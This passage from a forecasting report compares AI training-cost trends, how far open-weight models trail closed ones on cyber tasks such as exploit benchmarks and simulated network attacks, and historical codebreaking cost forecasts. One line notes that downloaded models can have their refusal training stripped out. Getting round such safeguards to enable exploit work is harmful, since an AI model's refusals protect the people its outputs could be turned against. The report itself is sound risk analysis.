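The evidence from real models is inconclusive. Few companies disclose how much computation they use, so the paper used the number of parameters instead. It predicted that the gap between 7-billion-parameter models and the best models would peak around 2027, but on one broad benchmark the gap was widest in 2023 and 2024. The prediction might still be right, because the series is short and recent small models often benefit from distillation.

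The later experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues suggest that the assumption of equal gains from algorithms is also doubtful. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that larger gains for larger models have the same effect as faster growth in the leader's investment, so the small developer still catches up in the long run. It makes the same argument about secret methods, as long as some progress is shared. This supports eventual convergence but not the estimated date, because a developer who gains 1.7-fold a year from algorithms instead of 2.8-fold needs about 60 per cent longer to reach any fixed level of capability.

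### GPT-2: reproduced before the price fell

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first withheld the full version because people might misuse it. That August, two recent Brown University graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a version they had trained themselves. Training it took about $50,000 of cloud computing. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson estimate OpenAI's own cost at $25,000 to $50,000, so the price had not fallen. The graduates succeeded because OpenAI had published its methods and Google gave them the computing for free.

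Anyone paying out of their own savings had to wait longer. In early 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reported training a model to GPT-2's level for about $73, and put the original cost in 2019 at $43,000. The cost therefore fell about 2.5-fold a year over seven years. At this average rate, a person with $1,000 could have afforded to train such a model in 2023. Under the values in Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson's model, the cost would have fallen 3.9-fold a year, reaching $1,000 in late 2021 and about $3 in 2026.

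After allowing for cheaper hardware, better algorithms cut the cost only about 1.7-fold a year. One project is weak evidence, but it fits the finding that small models gain less from new algorithms. A forecaster who applied Scher's sixtyfold rate to GPT-2 would have greatly overestimated the fall in cost, though Scher studied later and mostly much larger models.

### GPT-3: waiting for a team, not a price

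Meta published OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to match GPT-3, in May 2022, two years after OpenAI described GPT-3. Meta could already afford the training when OpenAI's paper came out, so the delay must have had other causes, such as finding the engineers or deciding that the project was worthwhile. Pilz and colleagues note that training on that scale is difficult and that money for chips does not guarantee a good model.

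OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, did substantially better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge after about the same amount of training computation. Epoch AI calculates from this that algorithms improved two- to fivefold a year.

A determined team can sometimes reproduce a capability much sooner than cost trends suggest. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a small group of academics who came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about the model was public. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, sometimes with several times less computation. Knowing that a capability is possible seems to persuade people to work on it, and price records would not capture this effect.

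### DeepSeek-V3 and the cost of a final run

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model's full training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, or about $5.6 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released five months earlier, had taken 30.84 million chip-hours on more powerful H100s and performed no better, according to Sanderson and colleagues.

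An elevenfold saving in five months would compound to more than 300-fold in a year, far above even Scher's estimate. The saving was probably so large partly because Meta had used an unusually large amount of computation for the performance it got. Sanderson and colleagues caution that the chips and methods differed in many ways, and that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

Limited access to chips seems to have constrained DeepSeek more than cost did. Its chief executive said that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on shipping advanced chips to China. The bans may also have pushed the company towards methods that needed fewer chips.

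The $5.6 million covers only the final training run, not the earlier research and failed experiments. Epoch AI finds that two other Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, use much more computation for experiments than for final runs. If experiments raise the total to five times the cost of the final run, and costs fall 4.5-fold a year, the total falls below a given threshold about a year later than the cost of the final run alone. Someone who can copy a published recipe avoids much of the expense of experiments.

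## Measuring how far released AI models trail the frontier

Most actors who want an AI capability will never train a model. They will download one, or rent time on a model that somebody else runs, so they get the capability when a developer releases it. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, rich and poor actors gain access on the same day. A forecaster can estimate that day with a simple sum:

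date available = release date of the first closed model with the capability + lag

People can use a *closed model* only through its developer, who can watch for misuse and cut users off. The lag is the time that open-weight models take to match a closed model. Training costs affect the lag, but so do decisions that price records don't capture, such as whether a company publishes its weights.

### Subtracting one release date from another

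To measure the lag, researchers give open-weight and closed models the same tests, find the earliest closed model that did at least as well as the open-weight one, and subtract the release dates. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. The first closed model to match that score was Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro, which scores 153.5 and came out on 18 November 2025, giving a lag of five months.

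Measuring the lag from the last closed leader that Kimi K2.6 outscored gives a different result from the same scores. Kimi K2.6 did not quite match Gemini 3 Pro, so that leader was OpenAI's GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and was more than eight months old by then. The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so the model may be level with closed models from early 2026.

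Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by 3.5 months on average since January 2023, with a 90 per cent range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up unless the closed model was significantly better.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had trailed closed models by an average of four months so far that year. For each day, it took the best open-weight model then available and measured the time back to the most recent date when no closed model was significantly better. The average would have been six months if the open-weight model had needed to score strictly higher than the closed models.

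The lag varies widely. Epoch AI counts DeepSeek-V2 as catching up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, whereas Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model at the time. The shortest lags matter more than the average for a government that wants a rule ready in time.

Another limitation is that these figures give the age of capabilities that open-weight models have already matched, while a forecaster wants to know how long today's best closed models will stay ahead. An average of completed catch-ups leaves out gaps that are still open, much as the Gryphon data left out techniques that were still spreading. Epoch AI's daily method partly avoids this problem because the recorded gap grows each day until a better open-weight model appears.

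### Why the estimates differ

Several groups have measured the lag for cyber skills, meaning the ability to find and exploit flaws in software. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its estimate in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). Epoch AI's own cyber estimate is by Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Lyptus Research made another, which appears in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The most recent general estimate is by Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

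| Published | Source | What the models did | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Epoch AI | General tests, on one gaming card | 6 to 12 months |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General index, 2023 to 2025 | 3 months |
| Spring 2026 | The Decoder | Cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General index, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber tests | 4 to 7 months |
| October 2026 | Barry | Cyber index | 6 to 7 months |
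| December 2026 | Raschka | General scores | 3 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Amazon's Ergo |

Open-weight models trail further on tests that developers could not have seen. Across 17 benchmarks in 2026, they were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Epoch AI warns that its four-month estimate may be too short because developers tune their models to public tests. Public test questions may also end up in the training data. Part of the difference may come from how the private tests are run. Testers who want to keep their questions private often run open-weight models through outside companies, some of which run the models badly.

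The Chinese developer Z.ai described its open-weight model GLM-5.2 as roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. In July 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the model performed significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had written. CAISI considered GLM-5.2 similar overall to a closed model released six months earlier.

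The lag also depends on the hardware. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that a single top gaming card, costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that the real lag might be longer, because developers often tune small models to particular benchmarks. The largest models it compared had about 33 billion parameters. The best open-weight models are far bigger, so most people would have to rent a server to run them, and the server's owner could notice. The gaming-card lag is therefore the better guide to when somebody could use a capability at home without anyone knowing.

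Raschka's two figures differ because they describe different models. By early December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. An actor can pick whichever open-weight model is best, so a forecaster should use the shorter lag.

A lag in months is also a poor measure of how much weaker the trailing models are. Lyptus rates a model by how long a human would need to do the tasks it can complete. For cyber tasks, that time has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Open-weight models are also 5.7 months behind the best closed models, so the tasks they can complete are about half as long.

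### How AISI tests cyber skills

AISI's July 2026 results cover two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. One set of tests had 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty. The easiest 18 were for people with a technical background but little knowledge of security, and the hardest eight were for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task.

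GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February. This held at every level of difficulty. V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also uses *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack on its own. One range imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released almost seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier of cyber skills.

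AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore combines a shorter lag on short tasks with a longer one on long attacks. AISI gives the longer figure less weight because it has only a few cyber ranges. When a model stalls halfway through an attack, the score does not show whether it lacked the security knowledge or lost track of a long plan. The ranges also had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds on them might still fail against a well-protected company.

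The lag has probably shortened from the 6 to 10 months that AISI found in internal tests of open-weight models released from January to September 2025. The newer figure may even be slightly too long, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models. Using different tests, CAISI also judged GLM-5.2's cyber skills to be similar to those of Opus 4.6, a model four months older.

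AISI compared costs as well, using the developers' advertised prices.

| | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| One long run on a cyber range | $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $46 (GLM-5.2) |
| | | $1.19 (V4-Pro) |
| One short task that both models always solve | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (V4-Pro) |

Five months after Opus 4.5, V4-Pro solved the same tasks for about 1/45 of the price. This compares only two companies' advertised prices, so it is weak evidence about the long-run trend. But almost anyone with a computer could afford any of these sums. An actor who can use a released model therefore reaches the crossing on the day of its release, and the earlier methods for estimating a budget add almost nothing.

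Safeguards made little difference to the tests, and anyone who downloads a model can often strip out its training to refuse harmful requests.

### Forecasts about Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave forecasters an unusually clear test of these lags when it announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically to find flaws, and the skill came from general improvements that other developers were also pursuing.

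Anthropic gave selected companies access to a model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before others had similar models. The programme's value depended on how long a comparable model would take to reach unvetted people.

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, gave the clearest forecast. He told Platformer that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up with frontier models at finding software flaws, which meant early October. He expected that every ransomware gang would then be able to find flaws and turn them into attacks at minimal cost. Anthropic wrote only that "it will not be long before such capabilities proliferate", a forecast nobody can score because it gives no date.

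Z.ai was less optimistic about its own progress. In June, LatestLY's *Beijing-based Z.ai launches GLM 5.2 open-weight model* reported that the company was aiming for "Mythos-class" capabilities by early 2027.

AISI said in July that its estimate of the lag was not a prediction of whether open-weight models would match the jump made in April. A forecaster could still have used the estimate to calculate that, if the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model would reach the April level between early August and early November.

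The other way was to assume that capabilities would return to their old trend. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into a cyber index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. Closed models on that trend would have reached Mythos Preview's level in November 2026, and open-weight models would have reached it 4 to 7 months later, between March and June 2027. These dates are very uncertain because Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for the seven-month lead is 3 to 13 months.

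| Basis of the forecast | When open-weight models reach the April level |
|---|---|
| Stamos, April 2026 | Early October 2026 |
| Z.ai's target for itself, June 2026 | Early 2027 |
| AISI's lag stays the same | August to November 2026 |
| Capabilities return to the old trend | March to June 2027 |

### What defenders did with the time

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, about 50 partners had used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6.

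Fixing the flaws was much slower than finding them. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is public and which often depend on volunteers. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as serious. Reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14 per cent. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time.

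Companies could fix flaws faster in their own code because they did not have to report each one to a volunteer and wait for a reply. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a generally available model, to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

The count of 75 came early, and Anthropic expected many more fixes. By convention, maintainers have 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder makes it public. That is half the six-month window Stamos expected, and users still have to install the update afterwards. A defender who started searching three months into that window could easily have run out of time.

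Epoch AI found that serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. It is unclear how much of this rise was due to a better model, because Anthropic had given Glasswing participants $100 million in credits, and a large search with an older model might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier AI tools.

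Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly a big advance in exploiting known flaws, but perhaps not in finding new ones. This makes Stamos's forecast hard to score, because it was about finding flaws. Older models may already have been good at that, and Epoch AI knew of no benchmark that could still tell the best models apart.

### When did open-weight models catch up?

GLM-5.2 had not caught up with Mythos Preview by June. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in exploiting known flaws in a browser component, CAISI scored it at 21.4 per cent, against 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview.

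On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after that. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* confirms that the company published the weights, under a licence with few restrictions.

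GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page, every gain came from post-training, and cyber skills improved faster than the company had expected. The score on ExploitBench more than doubled in two months. A forecaster who watched only the cost of large training runs would have had no warning of this improvement.

Z.ai's best-known result came from CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent, ahead of two newer closed models, Anthropic's Fable 5 at 83.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.6. But with 1,507 tasks and one attempt at each, chance alone can shift a score by about one point. Epoch AI had warned in June that the strongest models were already close to the highest score CyberGym allows, so the near-tie shows only that all three models were near that limit.

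GLM-5.3 was well behind the closed models on harder tests. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4, against 78.0 for Fable 5 and 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitGym, a larger test of the same kind, it solved 105 tasks within a two-hour limit, while the closed models solved 181 and 216.

However, those closed models were newer than Mythos Preview, and the forecasts concerned the April level. Z.ai reported a score of 54.4 for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview. Z.ai's scores for two other models were two to three points higher than CAISI's, so CAISI might have given GLM-5.3 about 52. That would still be well above the 40.7 that CAISI measured for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in late April. By this rough comparison, GLM-5.3 nearly reached the April level in August.

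Barry's October estimate seems to contradict this, since it places GLM-5.3 where closed models had been 6 to 7 months earlier. Whether it does depends on the date those months are counted from. Counting back from the August launch gives January or February, well before Mythos Preview, but if the count starts when the estimate came out on 16 October, it gives mid-March to mid-April, when Mythos Preview was announced. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarise the finding as a comparison with the top closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which suggests the later dates. If that reading is right, Epoch AI's index and the ExploitBench scores roughly agree.

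AISI gave a firmer answer in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026). Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November. The model performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. AISI called it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed the hardest range. Epoch AI considers Mythos 5 modestly better at cyber tasks than Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3.1 Pro had very probably passed the April level too.

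The window for defenders therefore lasted about seven months, from 7 April to some time in November, or less than five if GLM-5.3 counts as close enough. Stamos's estimate of six months falls between the two, which is impressive for a remark made on the day of the announcement. Assuming a constant lag also worked well. Assuming a return to the old trend gave dates at least four months too late, and Z.ai expected an open-weight developer to take longer to reach that level than it did.

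This is only one case, and the window might have lasted into 2027 if Moonshot had kept its weights private. Still, the result suggests that when closed models make a sudden jump, a forecaster should add the usual lag to the date of the jump instead of waiting for the trend to catch up.

### Attacks since September

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Organisations in several sectors reported incidents (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that was designed to test a client's defences and runs AI models as agents. The NCSC said they combined it with cheap open-weight models or access to closed models from illegal resellers.

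The rise began within weeks of the release of GLM-5.3's weights, but the timing is weak evidence that the model caused it. The NCSC does not single out GLM-5.3 in its account. Axios reported that researchers had already found open-source AI agents in an attack on Taiwan's government in August, before anyone could download the model. Illegal resellers also gave attackers a route that did not depend on open-weight releases, so a forecast based only on the lag would have missed it.

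The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses in these attacks was "new or novel", and that the tools gave attackers nothing they could not have had before. The agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than people, but also easy to detect. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen.

This differs from what most of the April warnings described. Stamos had expected criminals to find new flaws and exploit them, but the attackers mostly used old weaknesses that organisations had left open. Models much less capable than Mythos Preview may have been enough for that. A forecaster of everyday cybercrime should therefore have set a lower threshold, which would have given an earlier date. The more serious attacks may not have had time to appear yet, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public for less than a month when the NCSC wrote.

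Price is unlikely to delay attackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October test in which GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for roughly $1,000 each. But an attacker with an exploit still has to reach a victim and profit from the attack.

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who supports open-weight models, has wavered on how to read this record. A few weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out, he wrote that the model had crossed the Mythos threshold and that little had changed. He concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become public in April. After that, a run of disclosures of critical flaws in popular software, which some people called "Black October", coincided with reports of more hacks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it and doubted that "fine" was the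 right word. He now expected an expensive period in which the software industry would have to change how it works.

Lambert's original argument depended on GLM-5.3 reaching the April level, but the ExploitBench scores suggest that it fell slightly short. Even a perfect match in August could not show what would have happened in April, because defenders had by August spent more than four months finding and fixing flaws with a model that attackers did not have.

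## Comparing with codebreaking, where cost forecasts set retirement dates

Cryptographers have estimated what attacks would cost, and who could pay for them, since at least the 1970s. They use these estimates to decide when people should stop relying on a method, ideally years before anyone can break it. Many of the forecasts can now be checked against publicly known breaks, so codebreaking is a better test of cost forecasting than DNA synthesis or AI.

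A *key* is the secret number that unlocks an encrypted message, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. A *hash function* turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. A *collision* is two different files with the same fingerprint, which can let a forger pass off one document as another that somebody has signed.

### A price list for attackers

The simplest attack on an encrypted message is to try every key until one works. Its cost is easy to calculate because twice as much hardware finds the key in half the time. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) calculated the cost for attackers with different budgets. One of its main examples was the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with 56-bit keys that the US government adopted in the 1970s.

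| Attacker | Budget | Average time to find a DES key in 1995 | Key length needed in 1995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone hacker | $400 | 38 years | 50 bits |
| Small business | $10,000 | 556 days | 55 bits |
| Corporate department | $300,000 | 19 days, or 3 hours with custom chips | 60 bits |
| Big company | $10 million | 13 hours, or 6 minutes with custom chips | 70 bits |
| Intelligence agency | $300 million | 12 seconds | 75 bits |

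In 1996, Blaze and colleagues recommended keys of at least 75 bits to protect against the strongest attackers. They wanted new systems to keep data safe for another 20 years, because systems stay in use for years and some secrets must last for decades. They assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months. Each doubling requires one more bit of key length, so 20 years requires about 14 more bits, and they rounded the total to 90. This is the crossing formula in different units, with each spare bit delaying the crossing by 18 months.

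Encrypting with a 128-bit key takes little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit key, so a defender who doubts the forecast can use a longer key.

The recommended lengths were minimums because they were based on the assumption that nobody would find a shortcut. Blaze and colleagues warned that cryptographers consider this "a rash assumption" and that many of them would use keys at least twice as long. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, supported the meeting that led to the paper. Its members had a commercial interest in longer keys, since US export policy generally limited mass-market encryption software to 40-bit keys.

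### DES, broken in 1998 and withdrawn in 2005

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a DES key in 56 hours. According to EFF's *Cracking DES*, the previous record was 39 days, set by a network of tens of thousands of computers. The machine was lucky to find the key after trying only about a quarter of the possibilities. Dr. Dobb's Journal's *The Current State of DES* (1998) gives the machine's cost as $220,000 and its average search time as 4.5 days.

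The 1996 paper estimated that $300,000 worth of off-the-shelf chips would take 19 days. With computing power doubling every 18 months, that estimate falls to about six days by mid-1998, close to what the EFF achieved for less money. But the EFF used custom chips, for which the paper's estimate, updated the same way, would have been about an hour. That estimate used a flat price per chip, whereas most of the EFF's money went on one-time research and design, according to the chip company Rambus. A second machine would have cost much less. The paper's custom-chip estimate therefore fits an attacker who builds many machines better than one who builds the first.

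Dr. Dobb's Journal called cost predictions made since the late 1970s "dead-on", but at least one was less accurate than that. When the government proposed DES in 1975, critics estimated that a machine costing about $20 million could find a key every day. At the EFF's price, a machine that fast would have cost about $1 million in 1998. Extending the critics' estimate, with computing power per dollar doubling every 18 months, gives less than $500. The original estimate was probably too low, and the EFF's design may have been far from the cheapest possible. Still, many people in the 1970s correctly predicted that DES would become very vulnerable before the end of the century.

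The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) withdrew DES in 2005, seven years after the EFF broke it. The delay came despite warnings. Dr. Dobb's Journal complained in 1998 that the government had long denied that machines could be built to break DES.

### The price of a SHA-1 collision

SHA-1 is a hash function that websites once relied on to prove their identity. In October 2012 Schneier, in *When Will We See Collisions for SHA-1?*, published a forecast by Jesse Walker, a researcher at Intel. (Later news reports often credited it to Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer who had also worked on the 1996 paper.)

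Walker started from the best attack then known, which would have taken one ordinary server about 8,200 years. Renting enough servers to run it would have cost $2.77 million. Walker assumed that rental prices would stay the same while servers doubled in power every 18 months, and concluded that a criminal syndicate could afford a collision by 2018 and a university project by 2021.

| Year | Walker's forecast | Reported cost |
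|---|---|---|
| 2012 | $2.77 million | – |
| 2015 | $700,000 | $75,000 to $120,000 (estimate) |
| 2017 | $275,000 (interpolated) | About $100,000 (first collision) |
| 2018 | $173,000 | – |
| 2020 | $69,000 (interpolated) | $11,000 (estimate) |
| 2021 | $43,000 | – |

The attack became affordable about four years earlier than Walker expected. Security Affairs' *Cost of Breaking SHA-1 decreases due to a new Collision Attack* quotes the researchers behind the 2015 estimate, who had improved the attack and found that graphics cards ran it much faster than ordinary processors. Walker's curve did not reach the price they estimated until about 2019. In February 2017, a team that included the Dutch research institute CWI used sponsored computing time to produce a real collision. Methics' *SHA-1 Hash Collision Demonstrated* treated this as confirming an earlier estimate of about $100,000.

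Vumetric's *Hash snag* (2020) reports that the cryptographers Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin put the 2020 cost of a collision at $11,000 and of a "chosen-prefix" collision at $45,000. The $11,000 is about a sixth of the forecast for 2020, which was for an ordinary collision. The $45,000 is almost the same as Walker's $43,000 for 2021, but it is for a harder attack, in which the forger chooses how both files begin.

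Walker was much closer on the rate of decline. The reported cost fell about 1.7-fold a year between 2015 and 2020, and Walker had assumed 1.6-fold. Most of the error came from the jump before 2015. Walker had warned that the calculation ignored graphics cards and better attacks, so replacing SHA-1 was probably more urgent than it suggested. Some readers raised objections that would make replacement less urgent. They wrote that cloud prices fell more slowly than Walker assumed, and that the server Amazon rented out at that price was far less powerful than the one in the calculation.

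NIST advised in 2012 against using SHA-1 where collisions matter. *SHA-1 hashing algorithm could succumb to $75K attack, researchers say* reports that most browser makers planned to reject website certificates signed with SHA-1 after 1 January 2017, and that they chose this date because the attack was getting cheaper. The first public collision came less than two months after that date. Waiting until 2018, when Walker expected criminals to be able to afford a collision, would have been too late.

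Other users took longer to abandon SHA-1. In 2020, some software still used it by default to certify keys, and NIST has given federal agencies until the end of 2030 to stop using it altogether.

### Factoring records in 2026

RSA is an encryption method that also produces digital signatures. Each public key contains a very large number made by multiplying two primes, and anyone who finds those primes can work out the private key. Researchers measure how hard it is to find the primes by factoring numbers from a public list of challenges, and anyone can check an answer by multiplying the factors.

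The 829-bit record from February 2020 took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by one processor core), according to *RSA-250 Factored* (Schneier, 2020). On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu, of the AI company Cognition, factored an 862-bit number. Sixteen days later Stephen Weis, of Anthropic, factored an 896-bit number with the help of Claude and published the result in *RSA-896* (2026). The 896-bit factorization took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). Neither 2026 record needed new mathematics, and AI coding agents helped both researchers adapt existing software to run on GPUs.

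The record stood at 768 bits from 2009 until December 2019, when it rose to 795. A straight line from the 2009 record through the February 2020 record reaches 868 bits by September 2026, so the 862-bit result was close to the trend. The same line does not reach 896 bits until 2031. The February 2020 record had stood for more than six years, so part of the sudden progress may have been overdue.

Another forecasting method avoids guessing the attacker's budget. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Arjen Lenstra and Eric Verheul assume that DES was secure enough for business until 1982 and extrapolate from there. They argue that an organisation can rarely identify its attackers, let alone say what those attackers can afford.

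Adding one bit every 18 months to the 56 bits of DES gives 76 bits in 2012. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that tracks factoring records, puts the security of an 896-bit RSA key at about the same level. By this rough rule, such a key was good enough until 2012, and somebody publicly broke one 14 years later. For DES, the gap was 16 years. The two cases suggest that the rule leaves a comfortable margin against public attacks, though intelligence agencies may have secretly broken both kinds of key earlier.

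Many older systems used 1024-bit RSA keys. The team that set the 2009 record supported phasing them out but saw no undue risk in using them for a few more years. After 2013, NIST no longer allowed federal agencies to create new signatures with them. Both judgements look sound, since nobody has publicly factored the 1024-bit challenge number.

*Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring it would take about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit record. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $16 million. If chip performance per dollar keeps rising 49 per cent a year, a group with $1 million could afford it in about 2033.

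The date from that calculation already looks too late because attackers have other options. In September, TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) described a forgery technique that is practical against 1024-bit keys. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, made such forgeries cheaper and found a cheaper way to factor the keys (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind’s AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*). A forecast based on GPU prices would have missed these advances, but they did little harm because NIST had ended most new use of 1024-bit keys more than a decade earlier.

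### The weaknesses announced in December 2026

The standard replacement for 1024-bit keys was 2048-bit keys. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring a 2048-bit key would take 35 billion times as much work as the 896-bit record set in September. With hardware improving by 49 per cent a year, the cost would fall to that of the record in about 61 years.

NIST was already planning to retire these keys much sooner because a large quantum computer could break them. The schedule it finalised on 27 October 2026 discourages RSA after 2030 and forbids it after 2035. The replacements, called post-quantum methods, use mathematics that should resist quantum computers.

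Five weeks later, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of national security systems to speed up the change immediately. The agency's reason, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), was that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. The companies withheld the details and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The chief executive of Cloudflare, which had been briefed, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, was affected.

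It is still unclear how much cheaper these discoveries make an attack. But the weaknesses had always been there, and nobody could have predicted from computing prices when they would be found. Blaze and colleagues had warned about such shortcuts 30 years earlier.

The replacements could have undiscovered weaknesses too. In November Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some problems related to NIST's main post-quantum standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers that reviews such discoveries, found that the attack needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already far beyond practical reach. The panel recommended continuing to move to the new standards and choosing the highest security level each application can support. It also wanted NIST to standardise methods based on other kinds of mathematics,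 and wanted system designers to make each method quick to replace. These precautions help even if nobody can predict the next discovery.

### Why the method worked, and where it didn't

Codebreaking suits cost forecasting because the task is exact. A key either unlocks the message or it doesn't, and trying every 56-bit key took the same number of attempts in 1998 as in 1977. Computation is also usually the main cost, and its price is public.

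The forecasts also didn't have to be very accurate. Walker's was off by about four years, but better hash functions already existed, and browser makers could require them. Moving to a much longer key gives a user decades of protection for very little money, so an error of a few years hardly matters.

A correct forecast only protects people who act on it, and they must act earlier to protect secrets than signatures. A browser that stops accepting SHA-1 is safe from later SHA-1 forgeries. But an attacker can record an encrypted message now and read it once the encryption can be broken. The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data for this purpose. A message that must stay secret for 20 years therefore needs encryption that will last at least that long.

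Migration can sometimes go faster when the danger becomes urgent. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish moving their own systems several years from now, but both are now aiming for the first half of 2027. They have more money and engineers than most organisations, so their schedules are weak evidence of how fast a hospital or a small business could move.

### Which conditions hold for biology and AI

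DNA synthesis meets few of these conditions. A forecaster can specify a length of DNA and estimate its price, but the horsepox project showed that the DNA is only a small part of what it takes to make a virus. Defenders also have no easy equivalent of switching to a longer key. A vaccine protects against particular pathogens, and people cannot replace their immune systems when a new pathogen appears.

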